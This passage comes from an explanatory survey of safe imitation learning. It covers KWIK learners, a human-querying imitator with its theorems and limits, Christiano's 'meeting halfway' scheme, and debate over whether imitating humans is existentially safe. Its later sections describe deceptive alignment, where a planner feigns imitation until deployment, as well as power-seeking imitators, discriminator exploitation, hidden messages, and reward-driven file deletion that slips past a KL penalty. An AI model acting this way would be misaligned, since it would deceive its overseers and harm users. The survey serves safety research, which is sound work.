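FAGIL's safety comes from d, which a person wrote, and it learns the rest of its behaviour by imitation. This approach is better suited to preventing collisions than harmful answers to questions, because collisions are much easier to define.

### Asking the human when unsure

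A learner can also avoid mistakes by asking a human to make the decisions it might get wrong. Taylor and colleagues pointed to a precedent in the KWIK framework ("knows what it knows"), which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise outputs "don't know" and gets the answer from a human. If one of the hypotheses is correct, any answer they all agree on is also correct, so the learner makes no mistakes. The guarantee also limits the number of questions it asks.

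Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old story about a neural network that was supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Its training pictures showed every Soviet tank on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so it learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would have asked for help with its first American tank in sunshine, because the two hypotheses disagree there.

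With k hypotheses that each give definite answers, every question eliminates at least one, so the learner asks at most k − 1 times. This guarantee holds under distribution shift because the situations can come in any order and from any source. Conformal prediction, another method for handling uncertainty, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues considered that insufficient where a single error could be very harmful.

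In 2016, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple problems, such as short lists of hypotheses or linear rules with few inputs. They also require the right hypothesis to be among those the learner considers (realizability). Otherwise, the hypotheses can all give the same wrong answer, and the learner won't request the correct one. One version relaxes this assumption, but the number of requests can then grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for linear rules.

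Variation in human behaviour also makes it harder to eliminate hypotheses. If a driver turns left at a fork 80% of the time, one right turn doesn't rule out any hypothesis that gives right turns some probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, therefore weight hypotheses instead of eliminating them. They also drop the assumption that the learner can start again after each episode, because that assumption fails for a driving program with only one car. Their learner begins with a list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and then repeats four steps.

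1. After each choice the human makes, multiply every candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that choice, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Keep each candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all candidates at least as heavy as it, itself included.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it, and act with those probabilities.
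4. With the probability left over, ask the human to choose.

At the fork, suppose the kept candidates turn left with probability 80%, 75% and 70%, and otherwise turn right. The learner uses the lowest probability for each action, so it turns left 70% of the time, turns right 20% of the time, and asks the human the remaining 10%. If the human turns left 80% of the time, the learner and human together turn left 78% of the time and right 22%. If any kept candidate gives a U-turn zero probability, the learner never makes one on its own.

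As long as the human's true policy is among the candidates the learner has kept, the learner never chooses an action itself with higher probability than the human would. If it asks the human to choose with probability θ, then counting those choices too, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the human alone, and actions the human would never take remain impossible. This factor compounds with each decision, so with θ = 10%, a sequence of 20 actions can be up to 6.7 times as likely as under the human.

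The theorems describe how long this protection lasts and what it costs. Let w be the prior weight of the true policy and |A| the number of actions. The true policy stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The expected sum of θ³ over all decisions is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this sum is finite, the learner asks less and less often. Cohen and colleagues then prove that if an event has probability p when the human makes all the decisions, its probability under the learner has an upper limit that goes to zero as p does, as long as the learner keeps the true policy. This holds even for disasters too bad for any fixed scale of losses, whereas earlier theorems require bounded losses.

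These limits are numerically extremely weak. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the learner could ask 10% of the time for about 5 × 10²² decisions without exceeding the limit. Over 1,000 decisions, the limit on a disaster's probability falls below 1 only if the human's own probability is less than one in a number with about 158 million digits. The true policy also has a 1% chance of dropping out, after which the theorem no longer applies. Reducing that chance to one in a million multiplies the limit on asking by 10¹². For events that people cause rarely rather than never, the theorem shows that protection is possible in principle but doesn't give a usable figure.

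The learner did much better than this in a small simulation. An agent recommended restaurants to three clients, who would leave once it became clear that the recommendations didn't match their tastes. The learner chose among 531,441 candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the human about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would be about 10⁵⁰. The candidates included the true policy, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when it is missing.

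Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is unrealistic in many settings, and that a developer has to set α well below w, the true policy's weight, without knowing w. Letting the human make all the decisions at first can help. If each decision doubled w, ten decisions would raise it about a thousandfold. α could then rise too, which would shrink the limit on queries to the human by a factor of about 10¹². But candidates that differ only in how they treat ambulances keep their relative weights until an ambulance appears.

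The proof that unlikely events stay unlikely also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which isn't true if other drivers treat a robot car differently. It requires the human to be always available, which is feasible for a system that answers questions but not for a car that makes ten decisions a second and can't wait for someone to take over.

The rule of using the lowest probability grew out of an earlier design, a pessimistic agent that pursues rewards and asks a mentor for help less and less often. An imitator aims only to match its mentor, but *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) argues informally that the pessimistic agent could do significantly better than some mentors.

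### Making a human easier to copy

All these methods treat the human's behaviour as fixed and train a machine to copy it. Paul Christiano's 2015 proposal on Arbital, "meeting halfway", changes the human's behaviour too. The human has to complete the task while trying to make the discriminator mistake the result for the machine's, and the machine tries to pass for the human. The machine can learn the task if both can do it in some way that the discriminator can't tell apart. If the task is to move, but the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns nothing because the discriminator can always tell which is which.

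This makes the theorems' realizability assumption more plausible, because the expert chooses behaviour that the learner can reproduce. However, the machine may end up less capable than either party alone, and Christiano gives no bound on the error. The scheme also needs a discriminator that can tell success from failure and whose judgments the human can understand. Experience with adversarial training suggests that the discriminator and the machine should be about equally capable.

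The discriminator also needs more or less capability depending on the difference it must detect. Arbital's page on training human-imitators gives the example of people who always solve their Sudoku puzzles. A discriminator can check a solution without being able to find one, so it easily catches an imitator that fails. The messages hidden in cat pictures are the opposite case, because hiding a message is easier than detecting it.

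The page compares adversarial training with log-loss cloning, which scores an imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the human's real answers. Log-loss scoring removes the hidden-message problem. Suppose each human picture contains 1,000 random bits, and an imitator that hides messages can produce only 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. The imitator then gives almost every human picture a probability of zero, which is the worst possible score.

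But behaviour that a machine can imitate efficiently may not have an efficient model that yields these probabilities. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the human may be unpredictable, whereas an incorrect Sudoku solution is clearly a failure.

Christiano thought his scheme made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely, because the machine is optimized only to produce outputs that look human, not to bring about outcomes in the world. A discriminator that recognized catastrophic actions would also use them as evidence that the output came from the machine. GAIL doesn't fully fit this description, because its policy chooses actions partly for the states they lead to.

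### Whether a close copy of a human is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained by supervised learning to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation and easy to tell from a person.

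The first part of this argument is weaker than the second. Everyone in the historical record lacked the means to take total control, so we can't tell from it what people would do with the speed and numbers of an AI system. The argument also holds only if the imitation stays good in situations unlike the training data, which the ordinary bounds don't guarantee.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised the possibility that a model could be dangerous because it imitates people well. People plan, so a flexible model that looks for simple explanations of their decisions should learn something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the human one. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or stop caring about a goal once it is mostly achieved, while the model learns to plan without those limits. That model might then seek power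 as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and noted that small errors in the copy may be harmless and that developers might be able to exclude models that plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores a model on all the data, and that nobody in the data plans like an optimizer without limits. Suppose a model that plans without limits starts with 1,000 times the weight of a human-like model because it is simpler, but gives each human decision only half as much probability as the human-like model does. After ten decisions the two models have about equal weight, and after twenty the human-like model has about 1,000 times more. A model that plans like a human in most situations and without limits in a few would fit the data, but it would be more complicated.

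This reply works only where the two kinds of planning lead to different choices in the recordings. They may lead to the same choices on an ordinary commute, and then more recordings of commutes don't help tell them apart. The learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would ask the human in the first situation where the two planners would choose differently, provided it still kept both as hypotheses. Cloning and GAIL have no such step. Neural networks also don't keep a list of weighted hypotheses, and one might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits, in which case stopping training in between would be dangerous.

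Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection in 2023: an imitator must be able to plan in order to simulate a person who is planning, and it might use that ability to work out that controlling people serves its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. If the imitator simulates someone planning to order computer parts, no emails go out unless the imitator outputs them, and it outputs what it predicts the person would write.

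Another objection adapts Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument about deceptive alignment. A network might contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, nothing in imitation training requires the planner to represent a world that continues after the current computation, so it has no particular reason to prepare for deployment. Second, its only useful job during training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A constant could do this equally well, so further training should erode the planner. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated when the two parts share weights.

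They also point out that the 2019 paper's examples were reinforcement learners, and that systems that plan over the long term pose much greater risks. Their case is therefore weaker for GAIL and other adversarial methods than for cloning, because GAIL trains its policy by reinforcement learning. The policy is rewarded for resembling a human, but it can also earn that reward by exploiting the discriminator's errors, as some language models have done.

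Christiano's 2016 objection concerns the predictor's hypotheses about where its data come from. One is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting human-like behaviour, hoping some predictor will copy them, and will later insert a few deliberate errors that serve their interests. A predictor that gave this hypothesis enough weight would reproduce the errors. Cohen and Hutter consider the hypothesis far too complicated to compete with simpler ones. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing, and a hypothesis that picks our world from the same range without the beings would be simpler and make the same predictions.

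An imitator may also copy something other than a human. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) regard predicting human output as part of the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models. But a language model predicts whatever text would have ended up in its data, and some of that text may come from other AI systems, including dangerous ones. A developer can specify only what the data would show, such as a person's name on the text, which doesn't prove that the person wrote it. The argument from human behaviour doesn't apply if the model predicts that the author is most likely a machine.

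Developers often use an imitator to restrain a system that pursues some other reward, by penalizing the system for its KL divergence from a model that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this restraint is unreliable for an advanced system when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor.

The penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the human, and the imitator is uncertain in new situations. Suppose a person would never delete a customer's files, but the imitator has seen no similar case and gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. Deleting the files then adds only log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the penalty, which a large enough reward outweighs. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose replacing “don't do anything I wouldn't do” with “don't do anything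 I mightn't do”, using an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any candidate it has kept, and that asks for help. This imitator would give deletion a probability of zero if even one kept candidate ruled it out, but computing it exactly is still intractable for realistic models.
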